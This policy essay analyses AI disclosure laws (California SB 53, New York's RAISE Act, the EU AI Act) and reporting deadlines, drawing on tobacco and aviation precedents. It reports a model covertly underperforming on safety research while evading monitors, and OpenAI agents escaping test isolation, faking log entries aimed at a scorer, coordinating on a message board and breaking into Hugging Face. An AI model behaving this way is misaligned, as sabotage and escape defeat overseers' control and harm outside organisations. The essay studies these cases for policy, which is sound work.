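Leaks, lawsuits and investigations mostly reveal a company's risk assessments after the harm has happened. Legislators write disclosure laws to get some of that information earlier. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani et al.), which the legislature cited when it passed SB 53, argues for earlier disclosure about frontier AI and bases much of its argument on the tobacco case.

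Robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each pack that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger one, and weak federal regulation overrode states that wanted to go further. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a fuller warning, based on what the companies knew, could have changed how people smoked. They add that disclosure without independent checks would have failed, because the industry was also paying for research that made settled questions look open.

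The nicotine research that Brown and Williamson kept from the Surgeon General's committee best supports this argument. The committee called smoking a habit in 1964, and the Surgeon General did not announce that nicotine was addictive until 1988. A legal duty to hand over research might have shortened that 24-year delay, though nobody can show that the committee would have decided differently.

Tobacco and oil are famous because the concealment came to light and the harm was enormous. Bommasani and colleagues discuss them alongside three cases where regulation worked well (pesticides, building codes and seat belts), but include no case where a government required early disclosure and learned little for the effort. Their cases therefore support the claim that early, verified disclosure can prevent great harm, but are much weaker evidence of how often it is worth the effort.

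### How far the comparison with tobacco holds

The report cautions that AI companies may not share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies, and there is good evidence for this. Cigarette executives denied for decades that smoking caused any disease, whereas Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at roughly 25%. A company could give a general warning like this and still hide a particular test result, but the warning is hard to reconcile with a campaign to convince the public that the product is harmless.

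AI developers also publish findings that embarrass them. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause. A cigarette maker in the 1960s would probably have sent such a result to its lawyers instead of publishing it. But the finding reflects worse on the model than on any manager, and several states were already demanding information when OpenAI published it.

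Anthropic's filing for its share sale lists catastrophic risk, but this is weaker evidence of candour because securities law required the warning. The company's lawyers also have a reason to include many warnings, since investors can't easily complain later about a risk they read in the prospectus.

The comparison with cigarette makers is stronger for the companies' position than for their motives. Frontier developers also know far more than anyone else about what they sell, and they decide what to test and publish. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of 14 developers' openness, in which the average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about how companies reduce those risks. Models used only inside a company, such as Anthropic's Model 2, are even harder for outsiders to assess.

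Commercial pressure is also plain in the technology industry's lobbying, which weakened SB 53 before the governor signed it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is correct, OpenAI broke a promise, but haste could explain the missing assessments as easily as a wish to hide something could.

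Verified disclosure is useful even when companies have good motives. A customer can't tell an honest developer that rates a risk "low" from a careless one that gives the same rating, so the honest developer gets no credit for its caution. If an independent reviewer checks both ratings, careful work becomes more valuable to the developer. Bommasani and colleagues call this a "race to the top", and it would help most if the companies are as well-meaning as they claim.

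### What SB 53 and its counterparts require

SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to two groups of companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates. Their main duties are as follows:

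- A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It has to cover thresholds, precautions, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.
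- A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
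- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework either. Neither ban covers a reasonable statement that the developer made in good faith.

Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest of them, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

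The act's ban on misleading statements covers gaps between a company's internal risk assessments and its public claims, but only for catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It would not cover a false claim about how a chatbot responds to suicidal users. This limit may explain why the caption of California's November complaint against OpenAI cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by describing its monitoring as robust and its test environments as secure. The state can pursue that claim under the unfair competition law without proving that the risk was catastrophic.

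New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but gives developers less time. *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the two. The EU's AI Act is broader, and a voluntary code of practice fills in its details.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Sent to the EU AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
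| Report on a new model | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
| Risks of internal use | Confidential summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The same | Described in the confidential model report |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
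| False statements | Banned, in public or to officials, if about catastrophic risk | Banned in reports to the state | Fines for misleading the AI Office |

Illinois follows California's template from January 2027. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Cooley's "dual misrepresentation risk" arises because a developer now describes the same dangers separately to the public and to officials. This helps investigators because the attorney general can see both accounts without a leak and check whether a confidential summary rates a risk higher than the system card from the same month.

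### The Hugging Face incident under SB 53

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California took the position that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Comparing the known facts with the act's four definitions of a critical safety incident suggests why.

| SB 53's definition | What happened | Does it fit? |
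|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or change or theft of, a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | Agents downloaded private code repositories, and nobody has reported an injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no known damage near $1 billion and no known casualties | No, on the ordinary reading |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody has reported an injury | No |
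| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents faked entries in their own logs and many escaped isolation, during a test of hacking skill | Arguable |

Only the fourth definition leaves much room for argument. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that it was not a test designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. But the fake log entries that reviewers found were small experiments aimed at the automatic scorer, and breaking out of an isolated system isn't necessarily deceptive. The state would also have had to show that the behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's later "Critical" rating for Astra makes that easier to believe, but Astra is a different model.

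The act would not have covered the incident even if the agents had done far more damage. If they had wiped every server they reached and cost Hugging Face $900 million, the first three definitions would not have applied, provided nobody was hurt. California mainly requires companies to report harm that has already happened, and very few near misses.

SB 1047, the broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident. It defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for instance because a model acted without a user's request or its controls failed. The Hugging Face break-in fits that definition much better, although the state would still have had to connect it to a risk of critical harm. Sen. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho's outlet that the governor should have accepted the earlier one.

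OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August, five days before it published its technical report. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had once fought the law and was the first major AI lab to call for changes to it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. It also wanted developers to have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. Finally, it asked for stronger protection against models that get round a developer's own security.

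The proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which became public within days anyway. It probably would not have made OpenAI report the message board that its staff found in June or the takeover of its internal service in early July, because neither involved another organisation's secrets. Outsiders could not have discovered either of these for themselves. SB 53's incident rules already cover models that a developer uses only internally, and the official form includes a question about internal use. The high threshold for harm excluded this incident, and it would still have done so if the rules had covered more models.

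OpenAI's request came ten days before the legislature's session ended, too late for an easy amendment. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure. One contributor to the paper has since joined the state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

Fixing the act's definition of an incident will take a new bill. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and the two kinds of developer. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028.

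### What to publish and what to file confidentially

Bommasani and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure to disclosure only to governments, because journalists, academics and users are often the first to notice harm and governments have few staff to look for it. The Silicon Valley Bank case supports this view, because outsiders didn't know what the bank's supervisors knew and so couldn't press them to act. But a company may tell officials more if its rivals can't see it, and publishing details of some flaws before they are fixed is dangerous.

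SB 53 requires developers to publish their assessments of models they deploy to others, but lets them keep their assessments of internal use confidential. According to the Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state's portal takes incident reports and summaries of the internal-use assessments in confidence, and the public records law doesn't apply to them. From January 2027, the office will publish a yearly report on incidents with anonymous, combined figures, but it need not publish anything about the internal-use summaries.

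This arrangement leaves the public knowing least about the models it cannot examine for itself, including the one that ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A better rule would separate general facts from dangerous details for every model. A developer could disclose publicly that it is using a model more capable than any it sells, how it rates the risks, and what kinds of incidents have occurred, but give the attack methods only to the state.

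Disclosure rules can require a company to publish a summary or the evidence behind it. Few people would read all the evidence, which ran to 35 million pages in Minnesota's case. But a summary can mislead even if all its numbers are correct, as JPMorgan's did when it left out the change of risk model. The simplest remedy is to require a company that changes a test or threshold to publish the result under both the old and the new method at least once. JPMorgan would then have had to report $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one for 27 January 2012. SB 53's 30-day rule comes close, but it covers changes to the framework, so it may not apply if a developer alters a test that the framework doesn't describe in detail.

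Preserving the underlying evidence matters more than publishing it. SB 53 requires a developer to keep whatever it redacts from a published document for five years. The act has no such requirement for test transcripts, earlier drafts or staff comments that never appeared in a published document. A duty to keep these would add little burden, and it would prevent the kind of dispute that followed the destruction of documents in Rolah McCabe's case.

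### When to report

A fixed reporting schedule suits risks that build up without any visible event, such as a portfolio that grows month by month. Staff don't have to decide whether something is bad enough to report, and a missing report is easy to notice. However, a fixed schedule can delay disclosure. If incidents happen at random, a quarterly report will come about six and a half weeks after a typical incident.

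A rule that requires disclosure after an incident works faster, but only if someone recognises the incident. The dates in the Hugging Face case show how much the deadline and the definition of an incident each matter. OpenAI connected its models with the break-in on 20 July. If the laws had applied, New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, though neither law required it to.

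The deadlines would have mattered earlier, when on-call staff traced suspicious activity to the test and the agents' message board on 27 June. If the law had required companies to report any escape from a test environment, and staff had recognised this as one, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the attack began. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the attack. The case therefore supports New York's shorter deadline, combined with a definition of reportable incidents that includes near misses.

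A wide definition of a reportable incident can produce so many trivial reports that useful ones are missed. Bommasani and colleagues warn that this has sometimes happened in past reporting systems, and recommend starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it after regular reviews. One workable compromise is for companies to report serious near misses to the state within 72 hours and count minor ones in the quarterly summary. OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, which suggests how quickly reports could accumulate if the state required a separate one for every near miss.

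### Who checks the company's account

Some people think SB 53 should stay a disclosure law. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises it for leaving developers room to experiment instead of imposing technical rules or requiring approval before release. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and each person with access to an unreleased model adds a risk of theft.

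But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check what a developer reports. A large developer must describe whether and how far it used outside assessors, but it can lawfully report using none if its framework didn't promise any. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press stories, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. A disclosure law was supposed to improve on largely these same routes. The EU's code goes further and generally expects independent evaluators to test the riskiest models.

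An evaluator's independence depends on who picks it and who sets the questions. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish contractors hired by a developer from third parties with no commercial ties to it. Enron paid the auditor that approved its accounts, and Dyck and colleagues found that auditors exposed only about a tenth of the frauds brought to light by people outside management. METR took no payment for its review of the Hugging Face incident, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions on which the company had the most to lose.

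A better rule would let a public body choose the questions and leave expert groups to do the testing. It could still fail, as oversight of Silicon Valley Bank did when examiners with excellent access saw the problem but responded too slowly. Publishing the examiner's main findings after a fixed period, such as a year, would at least let outsiders judge whether the examiner had acted.

Legislators can also make it easier for outsiders to test models, which many companies' terms of service forbid. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith. Putting a safe harbour into law would cost the state almost nothing and give it evidence that developers had not selected.

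### Would staff stop writing things down?

The most serious objection to these rules is that staff will write less candid assessments if they expect outsiders to read them. A safety team might stop recording doubts, or a manager might ask for bad news by phone. Cigarette companies did something similar when their lawyers worked to keep research out of company files.

The aviation industry has dealt with the same fear for fifty years. In 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia after misunderstanding an approach to Dulles airport. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA jet on the same approach hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

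The US aviation regulator responded with a confidential scheme for reporting near misses. It soon handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names and shares what it learns. A pilot who files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The scheme has collected more than two million reports, so people will use such a channel, but the total doesn't measure what share of near misses they report.

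After an aviation accident, the National Transportation Safety Board names the airline and publishes what went wrong. The law protects people who speak frankly by keeping the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages and by forbidding it to release cockpit recordings, though it can release transcripts of the relevant parts.

The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. Since 2005 federal law has kept qualifying safety analyses by American hospitals confidential, while leaving patients' ordinary medical records available to courts. Yet in 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. In about three-fifths of the harmful events, staff did not think there was anything to report. A clear definition of what to report may therefore matter at least as much as a promise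 of confidentiality. Similarly, OpenAI's on-call staff found the message board in June 2026, recorded it and judged it safe to continue.

Aviation's practice of removing names from reports would have to change to work for AI. Removing a pilot's name hides their identity because thousands of pilots fly similar planes. But there are so few large frontier developers that readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described.

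California's suit has made the objection more pressing, because the state is using OpenAI's own account of its missed warnings against the company. Some lawyers at other developers will now advise their clients to publish less. SB 53 gives developers no protection for reporting promptly. A reasonable amendment would stop the state from seeking penalties over a near miss that a developer reported in full and on time, except in cases of actual harm or false statements.

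Protection for reports doesn't resolve the worry about internal memos, but the disclosure rules discussed here would seldom apply to those memos. The rules would make companies publish test results, ratings and changes of method, which already exist in formal documents. Staff comments would stay private, as now, unless a court or an investigator had a reason to demand them. A duty to carry out and record an assessment would also make it riskier to write nothing down, because a developer with no assessment on file would have to explain why.

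### Security, trade secrets and free speech

Most information about risk is safe to publish in general terms. Bommasani and colleagues suggest disclosing a specific vulnerability only after warning the people who can fix it. This is normal practice in computer security, where researchers often allow 90 days for a fix. Under this rule, the fault in Anthropic's bioweapons filters would have stayed secret until it was repaired, with a public account soon afterwards.

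Publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and it can give the government more sensitive facts in confidence. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. An investigator who reads that a test result was removed can ask for it, but wouldn't know it was missing from a summary that left it out without saying so.

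Developers may still take disclosure rules to court. In December 2025 xAI sued to block another California law, which requires companies to describe the data they used to train generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. By July 2026 the state was arguing that the law regulates only commercial speech, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

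The free-speech argument could affect safety rules more than the trade-secret argument. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than one that compels subjective opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that required online companies to write assessments of whether their services might expose children to harmful material, even though those assessments went to the state in confidence. A law that orders a developer to say how dangerous its model is could face the same challenge. It would be much easier to defend a law that requires the developer to report the tests it ran, the results, the date it changed a threshold and the number of times a model escaped, which are also the facts an investigator can check.
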